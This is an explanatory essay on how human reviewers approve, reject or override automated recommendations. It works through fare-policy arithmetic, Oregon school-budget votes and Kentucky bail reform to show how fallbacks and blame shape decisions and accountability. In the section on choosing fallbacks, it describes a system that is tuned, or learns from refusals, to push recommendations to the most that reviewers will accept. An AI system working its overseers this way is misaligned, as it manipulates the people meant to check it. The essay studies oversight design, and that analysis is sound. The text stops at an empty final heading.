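# Approving, rejecting and overriding automated recommendations: effects on accountability and decision quality

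## What it means to approve, reject or override a recommendation

Some automated systems only make predictions, such as that a bus route will probably lose passengers or that a defendant will probably miss a court date. Others recommend a specific action, such as cutting the route or keeping the defendant in jail. Hospitals, courts, insurers and public agencies often leave the final decision to a person, the reviewer, who can approve the recommended action, reject it or override it with a different one. That choice affects the quality of the decision and who is accountable for it.

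### Three actions and a fallback

A reviewer approves a recommendation by letting the recommended action take effect unchanged, rejects it by refusing that action without choosing another, and overrides it by choosing a different action. A rejection leads to a fallback that somebody else has usually fixed in advance, such as the existing policy, a safe setting on a machine, a new proposal from the same system or referral to a senior colleague.

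When a reviewer rejects a recommendation, the fallback takes effect, whether or not she has thought about it. Whoever sets the fallback can exploit this by making it bad enough that a poor recommendation looks attractive.

When only two actions are possible, rejecting a recommendation is the same as overriding it. For example, a judge who can only release or detain a defendant chooses one by refusing the other. In other settings the distinctions are less clear because reviewers can edit recommendations. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, uses "override authority" for the right to refuse, modify or replace an output, so the term covers both rejections and overrides. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for recording how people work with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence),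 distinguishes between kinds of edits. When a reviewer approves a modified version of an agent's work, the record should show whether she refined the same decision or substituted a different one. A reviewer who fixes the spelling in a fare notice has in substance approved the fares, while one who changes the price has overridden them, even if both pressed the same "edit" button.

### A fare policy, worked through

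Suppose a transport agency's system recommends a new fare policy based on a forecast of how passengers will respond. The policy is worth +10 to the agency if the forecast is right and −20 if it is wrong. The current policy is worth 0. The reviewer also has her own plan, which is worth +4 whether or not the forecast is right.

If *p* is the probability that the forecast is right, approval has an expected value of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. The expected values of the other options do not depend on *p*.

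| Action | What takes effect | Value at *p* = 70% | Value at *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Recommended fares | +1 | −2 |
| Reject | Current policy | 0 | 0 |
| Reject, with a worse fallback | Suspended service | −5 | −5 |
| Override | Reviewer's plan | +4 | +4 |

At 70%, approving is better than rejecting but worse than overriding. A reviewer should therefore approve if she can only approve or reject, but override if she can write her own policy.

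When *p*, the probability that the forecast is right, is 60%, approval has an expected value of −2. Rejection is better if the current fares stay in place. If rejection instead suspends the service until someone agrees on new fares, approval is better, even though the recommendation itself has not improved. Approval is better than suspending the service once *p* exceeds one half, better than keeping the current fares above two thirds, and better than the reviewer's plan above 80%. How reliable the forecast has to be therefore depends on what would happen without approval.

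These values describe the decision when the reviewer makes it, before the outcome is known. When a recommendation is 90% likely to be correct, approving it has an expected value of +7 and is the best option, yet one time in ten it leads to a loss of 20. A bad result is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, though it is often the only evidence an inquiry has at the start.

The sums also leave out the reviewer's work. If we subtract more than 3 for the effort of drafting and defending her own plan, an override at 70% is no longer better than approval. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, presenting each figure as an AI's answer. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, much like a rejection. Others also had to supply the right one,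 much like an override. The second group made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Copying a number from a table is far easier than designing a fare policy, so having to supply an alternative could well deter people more when it takes days to prepare.

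### When the reviewer does nothing

Two further settings determine what happens when a reviewer is busy, absent or inattentive. The preset choice is the option already selected when she opens the case, which stands unless she changes it. The no-response rule sets the outcome if she does nothing before a deadline. These settings can lead to different outcomes. For example, a form may open with "approve" already ticked but have no effect until someone submits it.

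Engineers have long distinguished a system that waits for consent from one that acts unless stopped. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Shneiderman objects to the scale as a whole because a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and he thinks good design can provide a lot of both. His objection doesn't affect the difference between levels 5 and 6, which is whether the computer acts when the human doesn't respond.

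The safety of a consent requirement depends on what happens when nobody responds. In the fare example, with the forecast at 60%, suppose the reviewer is on leave when the deadline passes. If the system acts unless stopped, the new fares begin, with an expected value of −2. If it waits for consent, the old fares continue, with a value of 0. But if the old fares expire on that date and the service stops, waiting for consent has a value of −5.

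*Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots. Most of them strongly preferred automation that needs their explicit consent, and they cited control as the main reason. When time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts on its own.

However, people can consent to an action without judging it. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems: When and Why It Breaks Down* reports a study in which 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict, either between the goals in the instruction or in how the aircraft's automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, so they failed to prevent actions they could have stopped.

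### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users discount information that contradicts the system, and that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, an undue distrust that leads people to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Both errors are failures of judgement, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

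Kahn and colleagues also measured both errors. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The researchers counted failures to follow correct advice in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The experiment is better evidence about over-reliance than about distrust. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are also about what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with algorithmic advice, including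 those where the advice matched the first answer and there was nothing to reject.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the reviewer approves the new fares, the forecast turns out wrong and the agency loses 20. People who ask whether she is responsible may mean several things.

Causal responsibility concerns whose acts or omissions contributed to the result. When an official approves a recommended fare increase, her approval contributes, and so does the work of the people who built the forecast and of the manager who bought the system. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and whether she was free to act differently. Liability concerns who must legally pay compensation or face a penalty. An agency can be liable for a decision in which no employee did anything blameworthy. The duty to give reasons applies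 even when nothing has gone wrong, so a passenger whose fare has doubled may be entitled to an explanation although the policy is a success.

Accountability connects these but is not the same as any of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues adopt the scholar Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Liability can be one of those consequences, but they write that liability without the explaining and judging first is "punishment without proof".

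A reviewer can easily have a causal role in a decision without much moral responsibility for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it before responsibility can be attributed. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case and cannot see the forecast's assumptions does not meet that condition, even though her name is on the form.

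*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS warns that organisations can make scapegoats of people in such positions when a system fails. It also notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

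Blame is also harder to assign when a reviewer does nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. If that holds for reviewers, someone who lets a preset approval stand may be criticized less than someone who overrides it and causes equal harm.

### What each action leaves on record

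An investigator who later examines a decision has to rely on the evidence the reviewer's action left, and approving, rejecting and overriding probably leave different evidence. These differences are starting hypotheses to test against real cases, because institutions can change what they record and can assign blame in ways the record does not support.

The first hypothesis is that an approval shows little about whether anyone judged the case. A reviewer who spent an hour on the forecast and one who clicked without reading leave the same entry. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone examines the evidence and the reasoning. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes under a system's influence. It argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced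 it, the process is in effect automated, though this does not settle whether it counts as automated in law.

A rejection should be more informative than an approval because it shows that someone disagreed, but not what that person wanted. The reviewer who rejects the new fares might have preferred lower prices, a later start or no change. Organisations can ask for reasons, and the EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain a rejection. If only rejections require an explanation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and approvals stay unexplained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing both agreements and disagreements, which avoids that imbalance.

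An override attributes the decision to a specific person. Under *CHAP*, the record should preserve the original output, the changes, the result, and the reviewer's identity and rationale. This makes it easier to praise, correct or sue the reviewer. It may also make her reluctant to override, in which case reviewers would use the best-documented action least often.

Counting disagreements can show that no real review is taking place. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. But if the fare system errs in 30% of cases and the reviewer overrides 30% of its recommendations, she may still be changing the wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and says auditors should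 also examine reasons, review times and individual cases. *Guarded Commits* (2026) treats logged disagreement as a proxy for the outcome of a review, not a measure of correctness.

Both *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and the EDPS suggest having the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, which makes her approval more informative. If she wrote down nearly the same fares beforehand, her approval is evidence of a view she already held. If she wrote down quite different fares and then approved, an investigator at least knows that she changed her mind and can ask her why.

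## What takes effect after a rejection: school budget votes in Oregon

In the fare example, the threat of a suspended service made a poor recommendation worth approving. Similarly, voters in many Oregon school districts had to choose every year between approving the budget that school officials proposed and risking the closure of their schools. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built a model of such votes in 1978 and tested it on Oregon's elections. They showed how a bad fallback gives power to whoever writes the proposal.

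### The Oregon rules

Oregon's constitution limited the property tax that a school district could raise without a vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) simplify the limit to a base, tied to the district's spending in 1916, that grew by 6% a year. Under that formula, a base of $10,000 would have grown to about $247,000 by 1971, but a base of zero would have stayed at zero. In 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no base and needed voters to approve a levy every year (Education Week, 1989).

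School officials chose the amount to put on the ballot, and voters could only approve or reject it. After a rejection, the district had only its base and outside money such as state aid, which in many places was too little to run the schools. Officials could then ask again, up to six times a year in the early 1970s.

Rejections rarely closed schools, but one did in Estacada in 1981. Voters there, who had already turned down four similar proposals, rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635, and the superintendent closed the schools until further notice (*Oregon County Closes Schools Indefinitely*, Education Week, 1981). Officials knew the threat of closure was useful. Verne Duncan, the state superintendent, recalled that in better years "you could always say, if you don't vote for the levy," the schools will close (*Voters Threaten District Closures*, Los Angeles Times,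 1985).

### Why a worse fallback produces a larger budget

Suppose a reviewer judges a budget only by how far it is from her ideal, *v*, whether above or below. If the fallback budget *q* is below *v*, she will accept a budget above *v* as long as it is no farther from *v* than *q* is, which means any budget up to 2*v* − *q*. A proposer who knows *v* and *q* and wants the largest possible budget will therefore propose 2*v* − *q*.

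| Fallback | Largest budget she approves | Her distance from the ideal of 100 | Budget if she can substitute an amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Approving the largest acceptable budget leaves the reviewer no better off than rejecting it. Her ideal is 100, so with a fallback of 40 she ends up 60 away from it either way, and the proposer gets all the benefit of the agreement. If she can override the proposal with her own figure, she chooses 100 and the fallback no longer matters. The proposer's power therefore depends on both a bad fallback and the reviewer's inability to change the amount.

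In an election, the reviewer in this calculation is the voter whose support makes a majority. Romer and Rosenthal assume that everyone votes, that the proposer knows what voters want and that there is only one vote. They also assume that the proposer, typically a school superintendent, always wants more money, but may sincerely believe that the service is important. The calculation also works if the proposer wants only a limited amount. A proposer whose ideal is 130 would get 120 with a fallback of 80, and the full 130 with a fallback of 40.

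Voters can therefore gain by letting a district raise some money without their approval. Voters who want a budget of 100 end up with 120 if the district may raise 80 without asking, but they can end up with 200 if it must ask for every dollar. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal then before the US Congress to review federal programmes from zero every five years. They warned that it could strengthen agencies whose programmes nobody was prepared to lose.

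### What the Oregon elections showed

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated how proposed spending varied with the fallback, allowing for family income, the local cost of the tax and the number of pupils per family. They also estimated that the fallback worked as a threat of closure when it was below about $211 per pupil. Districts just below that level proposed spending 14.3% more than districts just above it. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the effect is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

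The simple formula predicted proposals less well above the threshold. It predicts that a higher fallback should reduce the proposal, but a 10% higher fallback went with proposals nearly 2% higher. The researchers had expected that uncertainty about turnout could push this effect in either direction. The Oregon results therefore support the idea that a threat of closure raises budgets, but not the idea that each dollar off the fallback adds a dollar to the budget.

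Voters' beliefs about the fallback mattered too. Districts would receive state aid, averaging $229 per pupil, whatever the vote, but the estimates are consistent with voters ignoring about 97% of it. If voters had counted the aid, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold, so officials benefited from a fallback that looked worse than it was. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses the extreme case in which only the proposer knows what will follow a rejection, so voters have to treat the proposal as a clue.

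These comparisons are between districts with different histories, and a district that spent little in 1916 may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. A change in the law allowed another test. In 1987 voters approved a "safety net" that let districts keep levying the previous year's amount after losing a vote. The measure passed by 223,417 votes to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. By late September, 37 districts had fallen back on it, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. This supports the model more strongly than the comparisons between districts, because the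 fallback improved across the state at a known date.

New York had a milder fallback all along. A district that lost its vote could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might cut activities such as interschool sports. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined 544 districts there and found no important difference in spending between those that ended up on contingency budgets and those that did not. The model implies roughly this result when fallbacks are close to what voters want. But the researchers could not measure the fallback in districts that passed a budget, so the New York data do not test the central claim directly. They also found that votes in large districts were close to 50–50, as one would expect if officials asked for the most voters would accept, while budgets in small districts often passed easily.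 Much of that difference may reflect more varied opinions in large districts.

### Asking again after a refusal

Of the 111 Oregon districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. All 42 districts that initially rejected a budget therefore eventually passed one.

Officials did not win these later votes mainly by making concessions. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their model to a series of elections with uncertain turnout and predicted that each request would be smaller than the last. Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this. After a first defeat, 16 districts resubmitted the same amount, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut the request by more than 2%. The researchers also could not detect officials learning from the size of a defeat, though with so few repeat elections they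 could have missed a modest effect.

In some districts the number of "no" votes fell even as turnout rose, which suggests that some opponents gave in as closure approached. Changes in turnout also altered the mix of voters. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where an identical second proposal passed after more women with school-age children voted. A later "yes" may therefore come from different people, or from the same people under more pressure, even if nobody has come to like the budget.

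A proposer may learn little from a rejection. In the town of Sandy, voters rejected the school levy three times in 1985, and then rejected a trimmed version by 35 votes. The schools closed three days later. The town's mayor told the Los Angeles Times that many voters could not afford the tax, while some parents objected to what teachers taught and said that voting against the levy was their only means of control. The school board then put the same amount to another vote.

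Economists have since studied bargaining in which the proposer is unsure what the reviewer wants and can keep making proposals. The reviewer then has a reason to refuse even an acceptable offer, in the hope of a better one. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that this can largely cancel the proposer's power when both sides are patient. But they find that the proposer can keep that power through what they call leapfrogging.

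Whether a refusal helps the reviewer depends on what the proposer infers from it. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer wants 100, and the reviewer's ideal is either 40 or 70. She would accept 80 in either case, but the proposer can instead start with about 40. If her ideal is 40, she accepts. If it is 70, she has little reason to accept, because 40 is as far from her ideal as the 100 she expects next. The proposer infers from her refusal that her ideal is 70 and insists on 100, which she accepts because 0 is worse. On average, this gets the proposer a higher figure than offering 80 if the chance that her ideal is 70 exceeds two thirds.

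A proposer can gain even more if each approved proposal becomes the fallback for the next vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a group of voters who face a series of such proposals. Under fairly broad conditions on the voters' preferences, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters anticipate later proposals.

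### Choosing a fallback for automated recommendations

These studies concern elections and bargaining between people, so applying the model to automated recommendations is an inference. The model can apply even if the system has no aims of its own, because an objective set by a vendor or agency can have the same effect as a superintendent's wish for a larger budget. Suppose a hospital's purchasing software recommends how much of a supply to order, and the vendor tunes it to produce the largest orders that managers will still approve. A manager who wants 100 boxes, and who will have only 40 if she refuses, may approve 160, but she would order 100 if she could edit the quantity.

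The danger is smaller when the system's objective matches the reviewer's, or when nobody tunes the recommendations to what reviewers will accept. It could be greater than in Oregon when the system learns from refusals, because software may record thousands of decisions and could find the limit of what each reviewer will accept much more precisely than school officials could with a few elections a year.

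Organisations can choose among several fallbacks. The comparison below extends the reasoning from Oregon and is not a set of measured results.

| Fallback | Cost of a rejection | Risk of wearing the reviewer down | Who should answer for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The faults of the present policy, which may grow | Low if the refusal stands for a fixed period | The body responsible for the policy, and the reviewer for keeping it |
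| Safe setting | Lost service until someone restores it | High if the losses mount by the hour | Whoever chose the setting, and the reviewer for using it |
| New proposal | Delay and another review | Highest, especially without a limit on attempts | The reviewer who finally approves, and whoever allowed the repeats |
| Referral to a person | Delay and a senior colleague's time | Low if that person can choose a different action | The person who takes over the decision |

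Keeping the status quo after a rejection protects a reviewer only if the status quo is acceptable to her. Oregon's old limits were also a kind of status quo, but some were so out of date that falling back on them meant closing schools. Even a tolerable fallback can be hard to administer. *Direct Democracy and Administrative Disruption* (2017), a study of school tax votes in Ohio, argues that bargaining between voters and officials can disrupt the running of schools. Similarly, switching a machine to a safe setting by stopping it may protect the people beside it but harm those who depend on what it produces, and that harm puts pressure on the reviewer to approve whatever will restart it.

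Asking for a new proposal after a rejection is convenient because the system does the redrafting, as when an AI agent revises a plan that its user has refused. Oregon's repeated school budget votes suggest limiting the number of attempts and refusing to accept an unchanged proposal. In 1977, Oregon's legislature proposed both a limit and a better fallback. Districts could hold two levy elections a year, with more only if voters petitioned for them, and would have a safety net after two defeats. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)* records that 69% of voters rejected the measure.

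Another option is to divide the recommendation so that a reviewer can refuse part of it. From 1979 Oregon required districts to split levy requests into an "A" part, covering a base year's levy plus an allowance for growth, and a "B" part for anything beyond that. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985) explains that the "A" part was usually enough to keep schools open, so voters could refuse the "B" part without closing schools. Levies still rose 17.5% in 1980 and 20.5% in 1981. But the state was paying homeowners tax relief on the "A" part and not on the "B" part, so these increases don't show what splitting the request would have done by itself.

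Referring the case to a second person comes closest to restoring the override, provided that person has the authority and time to write a different decision. A senior colleague who can only approve or reject faces the same 2*v* − *q* limit as the first reviewer, with her own ideal in place of *v*. If she sends the case back to the system, the referral just adds another round of proposals.

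## Following a recommendation as protection from blame: bail in Kentucky

School officials in Oregon influenced voters through the consequences of a no vote. A recommendation can also influence a reviewer who is free to reject it, because following it may protect her from blame if the decision turns out badly. Kentucky offers a rare test of this idea because its judges already had risk predictions before June 2011, when the legislature began telling them how to act on those predictions.

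### Money bail and the 2011 reform

After an arrest, a judge decides on what conditions the defendant can leave jail before trial. If the judge requires money bail, the defendant must post a sum first, and people who cannot pay stay in jail without having been convicted. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

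Kentucky's judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a court employee known as a pretrial officer describes the case to a judge, who decides in a few minutes. At the time of the reform, officers scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Officers could tell the judge the level, but not the points. The level predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, with no advice about what the judge should do.

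House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, introduced a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, but officers now had to discuss the risk level on every call, which had previously been optional.

This was a big change, because about 90% of defendants scored low or moderate but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. The economist Alex Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14. The same predictions could have supported either cut-off, so the legislature's choice was a policy decision.

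The reform was less strict than it looks on paper. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. But the section refers to the risk a defendant poses and never mentions a score, so a judge seems free to find a higher risk than the checklist indicates. It requires written reasons only when a court refuses release under a separate rule, which credited defendants with $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, and doesn't expressly require them when a judge sets money bail against the recommendation. For certain drug charges, another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes does require the court to document why it refused release. Albright reports that a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Overriding therefore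 took almost no effort, so laziness is a poor explanation for what followed.

### Two explanations and a way to separate them

Albright compares two theories of how a recommendation influences a judge. It may change the judge's beliefs about the defendant or the consequences the judge would face for a mistake.

In her model, judges care about damage to their reputations. A judge who releases someone without money bail faces blame if he then misses court or commits a crime. A judge who sets money bail faces a smaller cost if the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. If he pays and then misbehaves, her strictness looks justified and costs her nothing. She therefore sets money bail when

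Pr(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > Pr(detention) × cost of detention.

Suppose a judge faces a penalty of 1 if a defendant is detained and 10 if the defendant commits misconduct. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, so its expected penalty is 0.5, and she requires it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release shifts half of the blame to the legislature, her penalty for misconduct falls to 5 and she will accept a risk of up to 10%, even though her opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

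If recommendations affect only judges' beliefs about risk, Kentucky's reform should not have changed bail decisions, because judges already knew the risk levels. If recommendations also protect judges from blame for mistakes, releases without money bail should have risen for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

### What happened after June 2011

Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Under House Bill 463, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out. Otherwise, a change in whom the police arrested could have looked like a change in the judges' behaviour.

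She first compared defendants before and after the reform. Before it, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterward, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%. (Her regression table gives 16 to 17 points.) The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. The main weakness is that less than three months of comparable data exist from before the reform, because Kentucky had revised its checklist in March 2011.

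Her second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those with scores of 13 and 14 pose almost the same predicted risk, but only those scoring 13 got a recommendation. After the reform, judges released defendants just below the cut-off 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because officers described the lower-scoring group as "moderate" risk and the higher-scoring group as "high" risk, and more of the higher-scoring group had felony convictions. But both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, which is about 40% of the release rate at a score of 14 (16%).

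That subtraction is valid only if judges were already hearing the risk levels. If some were not, the reform gave them a new prediction as well as a recommendation. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation after the reform and none before it. Crossing that boundary changed the release rate by 7.9 percentage points before the reform and 9.9 after it. The ratio of these changes implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases.

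In the other 20%, the label could account for some of the 6.2 points. If calling a defendant "moderate" instead of "high" risk raises the release rate by *L* points, the recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − 0.2*L*. The gap before the reform limits *L* to between 0 and 8.1, so the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright reports this as a rise of 30–40% for marginal cases. The range reflects uncertainty about the label's effect but not sampling error. The 80% estimate rests on a 2-point difference that is not statistically significant, so the true share could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

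A simpler check may be more convincing. Albright looked at defendants charged with misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these defendants are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The estimate for marginal cases has fallen. Albright (2024) and McKay's article of January 2025 gave 50%, and another version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gave 40%. The April 2025 version applies the 50% figure to all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and gives 30–40% for those near the cut-off.

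Albright also cites two studies with similar findings. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that when officials miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended, the error affected the sentence judges imposed. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

### Was it really about blame?

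The Kentucky data show that judges became more lenient towards the defendants covered by the recommendation. They don't show why, and they don't include what anyone said on the phone. Because the theory about judges' beliefs predicted no change, Albright infers that mistakes came to have less serious consequences for judges.

Some judges may have followed the recommendation because the statute used the word "shall", rather than to protect themselves from blame. The recommendation may also have given judges new information. "Moderate risk" doesn't tell a judge how likely misconduct is, so she might have taken the legislature's advice as a sign that it was less likely than she had thought. That explanation is less plausible for defendants with clean records, but a sense of legal duty could have affected those cases as much as any others.

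The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Albright calls this kind of exposure "liability", by which she means damage to reputation, not legal responsibility for harm. The abstract on her page at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis uses only the more cautious phrase "the cost of certain decisions". A drone oversight experiment, covered later, examines responsibility more directly.

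*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts elsewhere in the US. It found that judges selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive decisions, under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. This makes protection from blame a more plausible motive, but it also suggests that the protection can favour harsh decisions, and that judges may cite a score only when it supports what they want to do.

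### A model of what it costs to depart

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, examine what happens when a reviewer faces a larger penalty for a mistake if she went against a recommendation. The extra penalty could come from audits, lawsuits or public criticism. It could also be psychological, if she treats the recommended action as her reference point and minds losses relative to it more than she values gains.

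The reviewer chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Jailing someone who would have behaved causes a loss of *c*₁, and releasing someone who then misbehaves causes a loss of *c*₂. The system's designer and the reviewer agree on these losses. But the reviewer bears an extra loss of Δ₁ if she wrongly jails someone the system advised her to release, or Δ₂ if she wrongly releases someone it advised her to jail.

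Let *p* be her estimate of the risk of misconduct after seeing the recommendation. The last column of the table uses *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 3, Δ₁ = 2 and Δ₂ = 4.

| Recommendation | Highest *p* at which she releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂) | 25% |
| Jail | *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂) | 12.5% |
| Release | (*c*₁ + Δ₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁) | 50% |

If the judge thinks a defendant has a 20% risk of misconduct, the expected cost is 0.6 for releasing him and 0.8 for jailing him, so she should release him. But she will jail him if the system recommends it. At a 40% risk, the expected cost is 1.2 for releasing him and 0.6 for jailing him, yet she will release him if the system recommends that. In both cases she acts against her own estimate, which already takes the recommendation into account. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this behavior can make any recommendation worse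 than none, for instance when the extra costs are high and the judge knows much more than the system.

Their model doesn't fit Kentucky perfectly. The recommendation there was to release, so the relevant extra cost is Δ₁, for needlessly jailing someone. But that mistake is almost impossible to detect, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Albright instead assumes that following the recommendation makes a wrongful release less costly to the judge. In the example, reducing *c*₂ from 3 to 1 gives a limit of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, the same as setting Δ₁ to 2. Release rates alone therefore can't show whether judges became afraid to depart from the recommendation or felt safer following it.

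### When withholding a recommendation helps

If reviewers follow one recommendation too readily, the designer can have the system issue it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a system that gives no recommendation, or hides its risk score, when its prediction is uncertain.

One of their examples shows why this can work. A judge learns *H* about a defendant and the system learns *M*, each a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of misconduct is the average of the two. Both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, so the judge should release the defendant if the risk is 50% or less, which means *H* + *M* is no more than 1. The system tells her *M*, and she treats anything above 0.5 as advice to jail. If a release that goes wrong against this advice adds 2 to her loss, she will release a defendant against the advice only when the risk is 25% or less.

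When *M* is 0.55, she should release every defendant whose *H* is 0.45 or lower. But the risk is 27.5% even when *H* is zero, so she jails all of them, including the 45% she should have released.

Suppose the system hides *M* whenever it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The judge assumes *M* is 0.5, feels no pressure either way and releases everyone whose *H* is 0.5 or lower. At *M* = 0.55 she wrongly releases 5% of defendants, and at *M* = 0.45 she wrongly jails 5%. These are all close calls, so the avoidable loss is small. On average, it falls from about 0.101 to 0.001 at *M* = 0.55 and rises from zero to 0.001 at *M* = 0.45.

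Hiding every score would be a bad idea. At *M* = 0.95 the judge should release only 5% of defendants, but without the score she would release half. Withholding a score helps when the system has little information that would settle the case and the reviewer may know more. It also requires that judges not be blamed for releasing someone the system "failed to clear", because otherwise a missing score acts as another recommendation to jail.

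### Correcting excessive caution

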